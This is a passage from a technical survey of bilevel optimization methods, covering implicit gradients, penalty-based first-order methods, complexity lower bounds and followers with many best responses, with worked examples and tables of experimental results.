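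This method converges slowly because the leader takes slow steps. The squared length of the gradient shrinks like K^(−2/5), where K is the number of updates, so making it ten times smaller takes about 316 times as many updates. Later methods track the follower more closely. For example, STABLE adds a correction to the follower's step proportional to the leader's last move, and SUSTAIN uses momentum on both levels to average out the noise.

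SOBA, by Dagréou, Vaiter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for bilevel optimization that enables stochastic and global variance reduction*, treats v as a third moving variable. With their sign convention changed to match the one used here, each update has three parts:

- y moves against the follower's gradient, ∇g in y.
- v moves against Hv − r, the amount by which it fails to solve the linear system.
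- x moves against p − Cᵀv, the current estimate of the leader's gradient.

If all three directions are zero, then y is the best response, v solves the linear system and x is a stationary point of F. For fixed x, y and v, each direction is an average over the data, so one random training example and one random validation example give an unbiased estimate. Nothing is inverted, so the bias from inverting a sampled Hessian does not arise. The gradient estimate is still inaccurate while v is converging to the solution of the linear system. In the two-parameter example, updating v from zero with exact data and a step of 0.5 reproduces the Neumann values, adding one term per update.

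All three updates use the same point and the same examples, so a program can run them in parallel and share much of the computation. The updates for y and v can use the same step size, since the curvature of g governs both. The leader has a separate step size.

Random sampling leaves some noise in SOBA, so its steps must shrink over time. SABA, a variant in the same paper, stores the last value computed for each example and uses these values to correct new samples. The noise fades as the method converges, so the steps can stay the same size. Dagréou and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient falls in proportion to 1/T after T updates, the same rate as exact gradient descent on F. However, with a million weights and 50,000 training examples, the stored values take at least 400 gigabytes of memory. Storing one value for each batch of 500 examples divides this by 500, and linear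 models need only a few numbers per example.

### Stackelberg learning dynamics

SOBA assumes that a single designer runs both the leader and the follower. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff instead consider two learners, each minimising its own objective. The follower descends its own gradient, while the leader descends the full implicit gradient, computed as if the follower's current position were already a best response. Both gradients may be noisy, and the leader's step size shrinks faster than the follower's.

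The convergence proof assumes that the follower would converge to a single best response if the leader's parameters were fixed, and that the leader would converge to a single point if the follower always gave its best response. It also assumes Lipschitz gradients, unbiased noise and bounded paths. Under these assumptions, the leader and follower converge with probability 1 to a stable point of the joint process. In smooth zero-sum games, every such point is a local Stackelberg equilibrium. If the leader and follower start close enough to an equilibrium, a local version of the result needs the first two assumptions to hold only near that equilibrium.

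Fiez and co-authors warn that in games that are not zero-sum, the learners may settle at a stable point that is not a Stackelberg equilibrium. Zero-sum games differ because, at a stationary point, a small error by the follower leaves the leader's implicit gradient unchanged to first order. When the two costs are not exact opposites, the error generally changes that gradient, and each player's errors can feed back into the other's.

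The experiments are small. In a duopoly with a price of 100 minus total output and unit costs of 5 and 2, simultaneous learning converged to outputs of 30.67 and 33.67, while the Stackelberg dynamics converged to 46 and 26. By the game's formulas, the leader's profit rises from 940 to 1,058 and the follower's falls from 1,133 to 676. In a second game, each player picks a position on a circle, aiming to be close to a shared target but far from the other player. Leading lowered the leader's cost from −0.77 to −0.81 and raised the follower's from −1.30 to −1.05. This game has several equilibria, and the starting positions determined which one the players reached.

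Fiez and co-authors also trained generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to distinguish it from real data. The generator was the leader and had to reproduce the covariance matrix of data with 3, 9 or 25 dimensions. Simultaneous gradient descent cycled, while the Stackelberg dynamics converged in fewer iterations. Fewer iterations do not necessarily mean less computing time, because a leader's step with second derivatives takes more computation than an ordinary one.

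The paper also compares these dynamics with LOLA, a method from multi-agent learning in which a player takes into account its opponent's next gradient step. LOLA's correction has the same form as the response term, but with the follower's step size in place of H⁻¹, so it amounts to the identity shortcut. The points where LOLA stops are in general neither Nash nor Stackelberg equilibria.

### Tuning millions of hyperparameters

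The best-known demonstration of scale is the 2019 work by Lorraine and colleagues. Their program alternates several training steps with one hyperparameter step, which uses a short Neumann series, and continues from the same weights each time. In one test they gave every weight of AlexNet, an image classifier, its own penalty, and tuned the resulting 50 million-plus hyperparameters with only 50 training and 50 validation images. Validation accuracy reached 100%, but accuracy on new images was much lower. The approximate gradient was good enough to tune 50 million hyperparameters, but they overfitted the validation data just as weights can overfit training data. In a separate test with a linear classifier, holding out the usual 10% of the data for validation was enough with a single penalty. With a penalty for each weight, the best results came from holding out a larger share and then retraining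 on all the data.

A second experiment tuned a small network with 6,659 parameters that altered a classifier's training images. Without tuning, the classifier reached 92.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images. Three Neumann terms raised this to 94.6%, and three unrolled steps raised it to 94.7%. The identity shortcut, which uses no curvature information, reached 94.1%, about three-quarters of the improvement from either of the other methods.

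The third experiment tuned a language model on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, and lower is better.

| Method | Validation perplexity | Test perplexity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 97.32 | 94.58 | 100,000 |
| Random search | 84.81 | 81.46 | 100,000 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 72.13 | 69.29 | 100,000 |
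| Self-tuning network | 70.30 | 67.68 | 25,000 |
| New starting values, no tuning | 75.72 | 71.91 | 18,500 |
| Implicit gradient, 7 hyperparameters | 69.22 | 66.40 | 18,500 |
| Implicit gradient, 1,691,951 hyperparameters | 68.18 | 66.14 | 18,500 |

Better starting values explain part of the advantage over the older methods, since those values beat grid and random search without any tuning. Going from seven hyperparameters to 1.7 million improved test perplexity by only 0.26. The equal running times with and without tuning are surprising, because the paper states elsewhere that joint tuning takes a few times as much computation as ordinary training.

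It is harder to check whether a gradient is accurate when the exact gradient can't be computed. Grosse discusses influence functions, which use the same linear solve to predict how a model would change if one training example were removed. Researchers can check a prediction by retraining without that example. Later work found that the predictions are often inaccurate for deep networks.

### Learning starting weights and network structures

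In meta-learning, the leader chooses the starting weights x for many tasks. The original method, MAML, unrolls a few training steps per task. Longer runs need more memory and reduce the influence of the starting weights. For example, suppose the follower's loss has curvature 2 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and the step size is 0.5. A change in the starting point vanishes after one step in the first direction, and only about 10% of it remains after 45 steps in the second.

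*Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients* (Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues, 2019) instead adds a penalty that keeps y near x. On each task, the follower minimises its training loss plus (λ/2)‖y − x‖². If A is the Hessian of the training loss alone, then H = A + λI and C = −λI, so the derivative of the best response is (I + A/λ)⁻¹. With λ = 1 and the same curvatures, one-third of a change in x carries over to y in the steep direction and 91% in the flat one, however long the follower trains. A large enough λ also makes the follower's problem strongly convex.

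Rajeswaran and colleagues' method, implicit MAML, trains the model on each task to within a chosen tolerance, then solves the linear system by conjugate gradient to within a second tolerance. The method does not use the steps by which training reached its solution, so those steps need not be differentiable. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove that memory use does not grow with the number of training steps, and they report better results on standard tests of image recognition from a few examples. In a comparison that Hong presents, with ten classes and two examples of each, MAML and implicit MAML were the most accurate methods but were much slower than those that drop the second derivatives.

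Cruder approximations have also worked well. DARTS, a method for designing networks, turns the choice between operations such as convolution and pooling into a weighted mixture and unrolls a single training step. Hong credits it with cutting the search from thousands of GPU-days to a few. In network pruning, the leader chooses which weights to keep and the follower retrains them. BiP drops the curvature of the training loss and keeps only that of a penalty on large weights, which makes H a multiple of the identity. It matched or beat the best results of repeated pruning and retraining, and a version without the response term did worse. When the task was to choose training images from CIFAR-10, unrolling ten steps gave higher accuracy than using a WoodFisher inverse and took 4.4 hours instead of 9.9.

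These followers are small by current standards. In their 2026 survey, Grazzi and colleagues still use experiments by Lorraine and colleagues to illustrate tuning with millions of variables. They mention newer uses in language models, such as training on a long input while processing it, but give no results for them. Hong considers even Hessian-vector products impractical at the scale of today's largest models and recommends methods that use only gradients.

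## Can second derivatives be avoided?

The leader can estimate its implicit gradient from gradients alone, by comparing either the follower's best responses to the original and a slightly altered objective, or the follower's gradients at two nearby points. Both methods divide the difference between two nearly equal quantities by a small number. This adds little error when the gradients are exact, but it magnifies any noise in them.

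### The follower's problem as a constraint

Let g*(x) be the lowest cost the follower can reach for a given x. This is the value function, and it turns the leader's problem into an ordinary constrained one:

minimise f(x, y) over x and y, subject to g(x, y) ≤ g*(x).

The constraint requires y to be no worse for the follower than the follower's optimum, so only a best response satisfies it. In the duopoly, the gap g − g* is the squared distance between the rival's output and its best response of (12 − q₁)/2.

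Standard solvers often fail on this constraint because no point satisfies it strictly. The follower's cost can equal g*(x) but never fall below it, so there is no interior for a solver to move through. Multipliers don't work either. At an ordinary constrained optimum, some multiple of the constraint's gradient balances the gradient of f. But the gap is at its minimum at every permitted point, so its gradient is zero and cannot balance a nonzero gradient of f. At the Stackelberg outcome of 6 and 3, for example, f has slopes of 3 and 6 while both slopes of the gap are zero. The correct answer therefore fails the KKT conditions, and Li notes that for this reformulation they are not necessary at a local minimum.

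Loosening the constraint gives the feasible set an interior, but it also lets the leader assume a follower response that favours the leader and isn't quite optimal for the follower. A tolerance of 0.01 on the gap allows the rival's output to be 0.1 too low, which adds 0.6 to firm 1's apparent profit when firm 1 produces 6.

A penalty method drops the constraint and adds λ(g − g*) to the leader's cost, where λ is a positive weight. If λ is large enough, f + λg is strongly convex in y even when f is not, so it has a single minimum, y_λ. This point lies slightly to the leader's advantage of the true best response and approaches it as λ grows. In the duopoly, a weight of 10 leads firm 1 to produce 6.32 instead of 6, and a weight of 100 leads it to produce 6.03. (Penalties can also handle followers with several best responses, which the next section discusses.)

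### A gradient from two follower solutions

Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *A Fully First-Order Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, use the penalty to estimate the leader's gradient. For a given x, the program minimises g to find y* and minimises f + λg to find y_λ. The penalised cost is then

f(x, y_λ) + λ[g(x, y_λ) − g(x, y*)].

Both y_λ and y* shift when x changes, but these shifts do not affect the slope of the penalised cost, because each point already minimises the part of the cost that depends on it. The response term vanishes in unconstrained min-max problems for the same reason. If ∇ₓ means the gradient in x with y fixed, the gradient of the penalised cost is

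∇ₓf(x, y_λ) + λ[∇ₓg(x, y_λ) − ∇ₓg(x, y*)].

This approximates the implicit gradient when λ is large. At y_λ, the slope of f in y is about r and cancels λ times the slope of g in y. Near y*, the slope of g is about H(y_λ − y*), so y_λ is about y* − v/λ, where Hv = r. Moving from y* to y_λ therefore changes ∇ₓg by about −Cᵀv/λ. Multiplying this change by λ gives the response term, −Cᵀv, so the second minimisation replaces the linear solve.

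In the duopoly at (4, 4), the true gradient is −2. With a weight of 10, the second minimisation gives a rival output of 3.8. The slope of f in q₁ is then −0.2 and the slope of g in q₁ falls from 4 to 3.8, so the estimate is −0.2 + 10 × (−0.2) = −2.2. With a weight of 100, the rival's output is 3.98 and the estimate is −2.02. Kwon and colleagues prove that the error is at most a constant divided by λ. Their method, F²SA, updates x, y_λ and y* together with gradient steps while increasing λ.

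Flat directions still slow this approach down. In the two-parameter example of the previous section, the true gradient was (0.5, 10). If the program starts the second minimisation at y* and takes ten gradient steps of the same effective size as before, the estimate is (0.5, 4.01). Ten Neumann terms gave the same result, because each step adds one term.

A large weight also makes f + λg curve steeply in y, so the steps in y must be short. F²SA shortens the leader's steps as well, which made it slower in theory than methods with Hessian-vector products, even with exact gradients. Kwon and colleagues conjectured that this gap was fundamental, but *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2023) proved that it is not when gradients are exact. The leader can keep taking long steps because, after minimising over y, the curvature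 of the penalised cost in x stays bounded as λ grows. In the duopoly, the penalised cost has curvature 2λ in q₂, but once the program has minimised over q₂, the curvature in q₁ is 1 − 1/(2λ), which stays below 1 for every weight.

### Bias against noise

If each evaluation of the slope of g in q₁ has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the error in the difference between two evaluations has a standard deviation of 0.14. The weight multiplies this error.

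| Weight | Estimate at (4, 4) | Bias | Noise in one estimate | Estimates to average before noise matches bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 50 |
| 100 | −2.02 | 0.02 | 14 | 500,000 |

Ten times more accuracy requires 10,000 times more data. A factor of 100 comes from averaging, because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, and another factor of 100 comes from the larger weight.

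The same reasoning gives the total number of samples for a whole run. To find a point where the gradient of F has length at most ε, the leader needs a number of updates proportional to ε⁻². Each update needs a bias of about ε, which requires a weight of about 1/ε and therefore about ε⁻⁴ samples, so the total is about ε⁻⁶. If only f is noisy, the weight does not multiply the noise, and the total falls to about ε⁻⁴. Chen, Ma and Zhang prove both rates, up to logarithmic factors.

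Papers define the target differently. Kwon and colleagues require the squared length of the gradient to be at most ε, so the rate of ε^(−7/2) in their abstract corresponds to ε⁻⁷ here, where ε bounds the length itself.

A symmetric estimate reduces the bias without extra computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* that the penalty estimate is a forward difference, because it adds a small multiple of f to the follower's objective and measures the resulting change. A program can instead add that multiple in one minimisation and subtract it in the other. In the duopoly with a weight of 10, the rival's outputs are then 3.8 and 4.2. The two direct terms, −0.2 and 0.2, cancel, and half the weighted difference is 5 × (3.8 − 4.2) = −2, the exact answer.

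The symmetric estimate is not always exact, but its error shrinks like 1/λ² if f and g are smooth enough. For the earlier follower that minimises e^y + ½y² − xy, with x = 1 and a leader whose cost is y, the true gradient is 0.5. With a weight of 10, the forward estimate is 0.5063 and the symmetric one is 0.50005. A smaller weight therefore achieves the same accuracy, and the total falls from ε⁻⁶ to ε⁻⁵. Both versions take two minimisations, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the forward one.

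### Differences of the follower's slopes

A program can also keep the linear system and approximate its Hessian-vector products. Hv measures how fast the follower's slopes change along v. To estimate it, the program evaluates the slopes a short distance τ either side of y along v, subtracts, divides by 2τ and multiplies by the length of v. The same calculation with the slopes of g in x at those two points gives Cᵀv. For the follower above, at x = 1 and y = 0, the slopes in y at 0.1 and −0.1 differ by 0.4003. Dividing by 0.2 gives a curvature of 2.0017, compared with the true value of 2.

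DARTS, the network-design method from the previous section, uses finite differences in this way. Giovannelli, Kent and Vicente (2022), in *Inexact bilevel stochastic gradient methods for constrained and unconstrained lower-level problems*, warn that its direction may fail to lower F even with exact gradients. The cause is probably that DARTS replaces H⁻¹ with the follower's step size, rather than the finite difference itself. This is the same identity shortcut that reversed the sign of a gradient in an earlier example. Their method, BSG-1, replaces the second-derivative matrices with rank-1 matrices, each a single column times a single row, so there is no system to solve. It did better than DARTS on a synthetic quadratic problem and in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks.

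*Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (Pan and Yang, 2026) combines finite differences with SOBA's single-loop design. Like SOBA, its method, MRT-FD, moves x, y and v once per update, but it estimates Hv and Cᵀv by finite differences. After each step, MRT-FD shortens v if it exceeds a fixed length, because a long v would magnify both the error and the noise of the finite differences.

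The spacing τ involves the same trade-off as the penalty weight. A wide spacing biases the answer, while a narrow one amplifies the noise by dividing it by a small number. How wide the spacing can be depends on how smooth g is. Smoothness of order p means that g has derivatives up to order p + 1 and the highest of them changes at a bounded rate as y moves. (This p is unrelated to the direct term p of earlier sections.) Order 1 is the standard assumption that the Hessian does not change abruptly. With order p, a formula that combines slopes at at most p + 1 points has a bias proportional to τᵖ.

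For a bias of ε, the spacing τ can therefore be about ε^(1/p). The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/τ², so each update needs about ε⁻²τ⁻², or ε^(−2−2/p), samples. Over ε⁻² updates, the total is ε^(−4−2/p), which is ε⁻⁶ for p = 1, ε⁻⁵ for p = 2 and ε^(−4.5) for p = 4. If g is quadratic, the finite difference is exact at any spacing, so τ need not shrink with ε and the total is ε⁻⁴.

Chen, Li and colleagues had already reached nearly the same rate with penalties, by solving about p differently altered versions of the follower's problem. Their analysis requires extra smoothness of f as well as g, and the rate has an additional logarithmic factor.

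### Rates and lower bounds

The table gives the best known rates for a strongly convex follower, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Derivatives of g | Noise | Evaluations to reach ε | Increase when ε is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian-vector products | None | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Gradients only | None | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Hessian-vector products | In f and g | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Gradients only | In f | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |
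| Gradients only | In f and g | ε⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 times |
| Gradients only, smoothness of order p | In f and g | ε^(−4−2/p) | 100,000 times for p = 2 |

No gradient-only method can improve on the last two rows under the same assumptions. Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) proved this for noisy gradients under the standard smoothness assumptions, and Pan and Yang concurrently proved it for every order p. So Kwon and colleagues' conjecture of a fundamental gap was right for noisy gradients.

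Pan and Yang's proof uses a follower with a single variable and the cost

g(x, y) = ½y² + δ sin(y/δ)u(x).

Near y = 0, the second term is about y·u(x), so the best response is about −u(x), and the leader has to learn u to find its gradient. If the term were exactly y·u(x), a program could choose a large y, where the slope of g in x is large enough to detect despite the noise. The sine prevents this by limiting the slope to δ times that of u, however far y is from 0. A smaller δ makes u harder to detect but shortens the sine's period, and smoothness of order p rules out any δ much below ε^(1/p).

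The noise can then hide u in all but a fraction δ²ε² of the samples. The leader's cost is a long chain in which each discovery reveals only the next variable, and reaching the end takes about ε⁻² discoveries. Dividing ε⁻² by δ²ε² gives a total of about ε^(−4−2/p) samples. The first version of this construction came from discussions with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Pan and Yang then simplified the argument.

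These lower bounds assume fresh, independent noise at every evaluation. A program that trains on stored data can instead evaluate the same batch at both points, so that much of the error cancels in the difference. For example, if a batch overstates the slope of g by 0.1 at both of the rival's outputs in the duopoly, the difference contains no error for the weight to multiply. Pan and Yang mention an earlier gradient-only method, FdeHBO, that reuses samples in this way. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, it reaches ε⁻³ but assumes that the gradients and Hessians for individual samples also change smoothly. The ε⁻⁴ rate for Hessian-vector products also needs an extra assumption, that sampled Hessians are unbiased and have bounded variance. The ε⁻⁶ bound therefore seems most relevant when the follower is an outside agent whose noisy behaviour the leader cannot replay.

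The worst cases also have very many variables. For order 1, the number of leader variables in Pan and Yang's construction grows at least as fast as ε⁻⁸, which is 100 million for ε = 0.1, ignoring constant factors.

A follower objective that is nearly flat in some directions may be a more practical concern. Let κ be the ratio of the objective's largest curvature to its smallest. Gu and colleagues' bound on the work grows like κ⁸, so a tenfold increase in κ multiplies the bound by 100 million. For the noiseless case, *Lower Complexity Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* (2025) gives a lower bound that grows like κ^(1.5). Later work raised this to κ^(2.5), but the best known method needs κ^(3.5), so the exact dependence is still open.

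Work by Li and by Chen, Ma and Zhang shows that, without noise, extra smoothness and momentum reduce the gradient-only rate to ε^(−1.75). *Second-Order Bilevel Optimization with Accelerated Convergence Rates* (2026) uses full matrices of second derivatives and needs only ε^(−1.5) evaluations, but it counts each one as d times the work of a gradient, where d is the number of variables on the larger level. With 1,000 variables and equal constants, the full matrices would take less work only for ε below 10⁻¹². The paper counts a Hessian-vector product as no more work than a gradient, so its accounting gives no reason to avoid these products.

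### Measured time and accuracy

In published timings, gradient-only methods are faster than Hessian-based ones on large problems but slower on small ones. *Bridging Constraints and Stochasticity* (2025) compares a gradient-only method, F2CSA, with two Hessian-based methods on problems where the follower has linear constraints. The Hessian-based methods were faster below about 1,000 dimensions, but at 4,000 dimensions they took 22.0 and 22.6 seconds, while F2CSA took 7.7. All three reached similar losses, but the paper shows this only for 50 dimensions.

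*Superquantile-Gibbs Relaxation for Minima-selection in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) tested methods on a toy problem, running each for ten seconds. Two penalty methods ended with errors between 0.20 and 0.51, and an unrolling method with errors between 0.24 and 0.32. Neither approach was consistently more accurate. However, the follower in this problem has several minima, a case that none of the rates above cover.

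Kwon and colleagues tested F²SA on MNIST handwritten digits. They deliberately mislabelled some of the 19,000 training images, and the leader chose a weight for each image to reduce the loss on 1,000 clean ones. F²SA did at least as well as stocBiO, which uses Hessian-vector products, and did better when the batches were small. Kwon and colleagues suspect that small batches make the Hessian much noisier than the gradient. They also found that cutting off the Neumann series after five terms could add a noticeable bias. The result is consistent with the slower theoretical rate, because that rate describes the worst case as ε approaches zero, while the experiment compares a few tuned runs at moderate accuracy.

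Chen, Ma and Zhang tuned a separate regularisation penalty for each of 101,631 word features in a classifier of newsgroup posts. Their penalty method beat earlier gradient-only methods, while a method that solves the linear system did badly, which they attribute to a nearly singular Hessian that makes the system hard to solve numerically. A nearly flat direction also slows the penalty method's second minimisation, but stopping that minimisation early gives an answer of moderate size, much as a short Neumann series does.

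Curvature information can still help when even gradients are unavailable. *ZOBA* (2026) estimates everything from function values. On a synthetic quadratic problem, methods that built a rough Hessian from these values did at least as well as Hessian-free methods, even though the Hessian-free methods have theoretical guarantees.

For larger models, software may make second derivatives difficult to use as much as the amount of arithmetic does. Chen, Ma and Zhang also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, on eight graphics processors, with a leader that learned to ignore corrupted training data. Their method converged much faster than two other penalty methods, and they attribute this to the leader's longer steps. They did not test any method that uses Hessian-vector products, because they had difficulty computing those products across several processors. The experiment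 therefore shows that the gradient-only method runs at this size, but not that it is more accurate than methods that use these products.

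## What can be done when the follower has many best responses?

Most of the methods so far assume that the follower has a single best response, but a neural network usually has infinitely many. For example, the weights of a linear model with a million weights and 50,000 training examples can move in at least 950,000 independent directions without changing any prediction on those examples, and therefore without changing the training loss. The loss has no curvature in these directions, so its Hessian is singular, meaning that it has no inverse. *Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the minima of deep networks also often form connected surfaces instead of isolated points.

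A model with two weights shows what this does to the implicit gradient. The leader picks the label x of the only training example, whose two features both equal 1, so the model predicts y₁ + y₂ for it. The validation example has features 1 and 0 and the label 2, so the model predicts y₁ for it. The costs are

g(x, y) = ½(y₁ + y₂ − x)², f(y) = ½(y₁ − 2)².

Every pair of weights that adds up to x is a best response. If x rises by 1, the sum must rise by 1, but g does not determine how the increase is split between the weights. At x = 2 with weights (1, 1), the slope of f in y₁ is −1. If only y₁ rises, the gradient of F is −1. If both weights rise equally, the gradient is −½, and if y₁ falls by 1 while y₂ rises by 2, it is +1. The linear system Hv = r has no solution, because it requires v₁ + v₂ to equal both −1 and 0.

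A common convention is to replace the inverse with the Moore-Penrose pseudoinverse, which inverts H only in directions with curvature. This assumes that the follower makes the smallest response that keeps it optimal, which here is the equal split. In *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) call the result the "exact" gradient, with "exact" in quotation marks.

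### Why convexity is not enough

F can jump when the follower's problem is merely convex, as earlier examples showed. In *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023) prove that a near-stationary point can be impossible to reach even when F is smooth and the follower has a single best response.

Their theorem covers zero-respecting algorithms, which start with every variable at zero and change a variable only after computing a gradient whose entry for that variable is nonzero. These include gradient descent and the main linear-solve, unrolling and penalty methods of the previous two sections.

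Suppose the leader makes T updates and the follower takes K steps for each. The construction gives the follower q = 2TK variables, linked in a chain:

g(y) = ⅛(y₁ − 1/√q)² + ⅛[(y₂ − y₁)² + (y₃ − y₂)² + … ].

At the best response, every variable equals 1/√q. At the start, only y₁ has a nonzero slope. y₂ gets one after y₁ moves, and so on along the chain, so each gradient step moves at most one new variable away from zero. After all TK steps, the second half of the chain is still at zero. The leader's objective is (x + 1)² times a quantity that depends only on this second half and is zero while those variables are zero. The leader therefore computes a slope of zero and stays at x = 0, although the true objective, F(x) = ½(x + 1)², has slope 1 there.

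The follower's best response does not depend on x in this problem, so the only difficulty is finding it. With 1,000 leader updates of 100 steps each, the chain has 200,000 variables. The follower's loss then starts only 0.0000006 above its minimum, yet its variables are a distance of 1 from the best response. An engineer watching the training loss would think training had finished. The result is a worst case, with more variables than the algorithm has steps. Solving the follower's equations directly would avoid the problem but is impractical for large networks.

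### Adding curvature

The simplest remedy is to add ½ε‖y‖² to the follower's cost, where ε is a small positive number. The Hessian becomes H + εI, which is invertible whenever g is convex. In the two-weight example, the follower then picks y₁ = y₂ = x/(2 + ε). With ε = 0.1, the leader's best label is 4.2, compared with 4 when the follower picks the smallest weights that fit the training example exactly.

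A variant penalises the weights' distance from their current values instead of their size. If the current weights are already a best response, they remain one, but the calculated reaction to a change in x is slightly smaller. At x = 2, the gradient is −0.476 instead of −0.5. *Implicit Regularization in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2021) uses this variant to describe a follower that takes only a few steps from its previous position, with fewer steps corresponding to a larger ε.

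Stopping a Neumann series early has a similar effect. Vicol and colleagues show that N terms with step size η act roughly like an added curvature of 1/(ηN), so the ten-term series in the earlier example added about 0.2. The choice of approximation also affects which optimum the leader reaches if it has several. In one of their experiments, the leader chose the labels of 13 training points so that a model trained on them would fit a single given point. Every approximation succeeded, but longer series led to smaller labels.

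A small ε barely changes the follower's problem but leaves it nearly flat in some directions. If the largest curvature is 2, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the ratio κ from about 20 to about 2,000. The earlier κ³ bound on how fast the gradient of F can change then grows by a factor of about a million.

### The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition

The chain example was hard because the follower could be almost optimal in cost and still far from its best response. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition rules this out. It requires, for some fixed μ > 0 and every x and y,

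‖∇g‖² ≥ 2μ(g(x, y) − g*(x)),

where the gradient is in y and g*(x) is the follower's lowest cost. The two-weight example satisfies it with μ = 2. The condition allows many minima and does not require convexity, but every stationary point of g must be a global minimum.

For smooth g, the PL condition also guarantees that the distance from any y to the nearest best response is at most a constant τ times the length of the gradient of g with respect to y. The set of best responses therefore cannot jump as the leader moves. If y is a best response to x, this gradient is zero at (x, y). When the leader moves to x′ and y stays fixed, the gradient's length is at most L‖x′ − x‖, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change. So some best response to x′ lies within τL‖x′ − x‖ of y.

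F can still have kinks. In an example from Chen, Xu and Zhang, the leader minimises xy₁, the follower minimises ½y₂², and y₁ can be anything from 0 to 1. An optimistic follower picks y₁ = 0 when x is positive and y₁ = 1 when x is negative, so F(x) is the smaller of x and 0.

To obtain a gradient everywhere, later work adopts an assumption introduced by Kwon and co-authors that σf + g satisfies the PL condition with the same μ for every small σ ≥ 0. Under this assumption, the computation a penalty method needs grows at the same rates as for a strongly convex follower as the target accuracy tightens, with or without noise.

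But this assumption holds only if the leader is indifferent between all the follower's best responses, which rules out the two-weight example. The assumption implies that the minimisers of σf + g come arbitrarily close to every best response as σ shrinks. The leader's objective f is never higher at such a minimiser than at a best response, since otherwise the best response would have a lower σf + g. In the limit, f therefore cannot be higher at one best response than at another.

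### Set smoothness

Chen, Li and So (2025), in *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization*, drop the assumption about σf + g. They require the PL condition for g alone, suitably smooth costs and a convex set of best responses. They prove that this set then moves smoothly. Specifically, if y is any best response to the midpoint of x₁ and x₂, then x₁ and x₂ have best responses that are at most a constant times ‖x₁ − x₂‖ apart and whose midpoint is within a constant times ‖x₁ − x₂‖² of y. The same holds for other weighted averages.

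As a result, any kinks in F all point the same way. They are ridges, like −|x| at zero, for the optimistic F and valleys, like |x|, for the pessimistic F. This is enough structure for a method that uses only values of F. It picks a random direction, compares F at two points on either side of x, and moves towards the point where F is lower. The method ends close to a point where some average of the gradients very close to it is nearly zero. Earlier guarantees for such problems allowed averages over a wider region, which is a weaker test.

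The number of evaluations grows like m/ε⁴ for m leader variables, where ε is now the target accuracy. For a million hyperparameters and ε = 0.1, this is ten billion evaluations, ignoring constants. Each one requires a search for the follower's best or worst tied response. The convexity requirement also excludes most neural networks. Even a model that multiplies two weights and must satisfy y₁y₂ = 1 has two separate curves of best responses. Limits on the follower's variables can also invalidate the result.

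### Selecting before differentiating

Masiha and colleagues allow curved sets of best responses. They assume that g satisfies the PL condition near its minima and that the minima form one connected, bounded surface. They prove that if exactly one point on this surface is best for the leader for every x near the current one, then the optimistic F has a gradient, and the pseudoinverse formula gives it.

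The ambiguity disappears at the leader's favourite point because small moves along the surface do not change f to first order there. Hv = r then has a solution, and every way of sharing the response gives the same gradient. Ties between favourite points still cause kinks in F. Suppose the follower is indifferent between all points on a circle of radius 1 and the leader minimises xy₁ + y₂². The leader's favourite point has y₁ = −1 when x is positive and y₁ = 1 when x is negative, so F(x) = −|x|, which has a kink at x = 0.

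The HG-MS method generates several candidate responses, keeps the one that gives the leader's objective its lowest value, then adds a little curvature and computes the implicit gradient there. Its bound on the number of gradient evaluations grows exponentially with the dimension of the surface of best responses, so the guarantee is of little use for a network with 950,000 flat directions.

The experiment on language models used a version that needs less computation. The leader set the weights of ten sources of training data, the follower trained a small adapter, and each of four candidates took a single training step. A final training run then used the chosen mixture. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems.

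| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60.1% | 60.0% | 78.1% | 78.2% |
| ScaleBiO, an earlier bilevel method | 66.2% | 75.7% | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Implicit gradient without selection | 73.8% | 68.5% | 80.1% | 86.8% |
| HG-MS | 74.9% | 82.0% | 80.9% | 92.6% |

Selection helped a lot on the two Qwen models. On the others it helped by about one point, and differences between random seeds could affect that result. Candidates that have taken one step are not best responses, so the experiment supports choosing the best of four training steps more than it supports the theory.

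When used for tuning, optimistic selection can also overfit the validation data. In the two-weight example, an optimistic follower always sets y₁ = 2, which fits the weights to the validation example and makes F zero for every x. The leader then has no reason to prefer one x over another. *Functional Bilevel Optimization for Machine Learning* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2024) warns of this kind of overfitting. HG-MS limits the risk by discarding the weights and keeping only the data mixture.

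### Settling for a weaker kind of stationary point

Without convexity or the PL condition, even finding one best response may be intractable. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Nonconvex Simple Bilevel Optimization*, therefore ask for less. They accept a point y if, for some λ ≥ 0,

‖∇g(y)‖² ≤ ε_g and ‖∇f(y) + λ∇g(y)‖² ≤ ε_f.

Roughly, no small move lowers g much, and none lowers f much without raising g. The method balances the two gradients at each step. With one choice of settings, it needs a number of steps proportional to the larger of ε_f⁻² and ε_g⁻².

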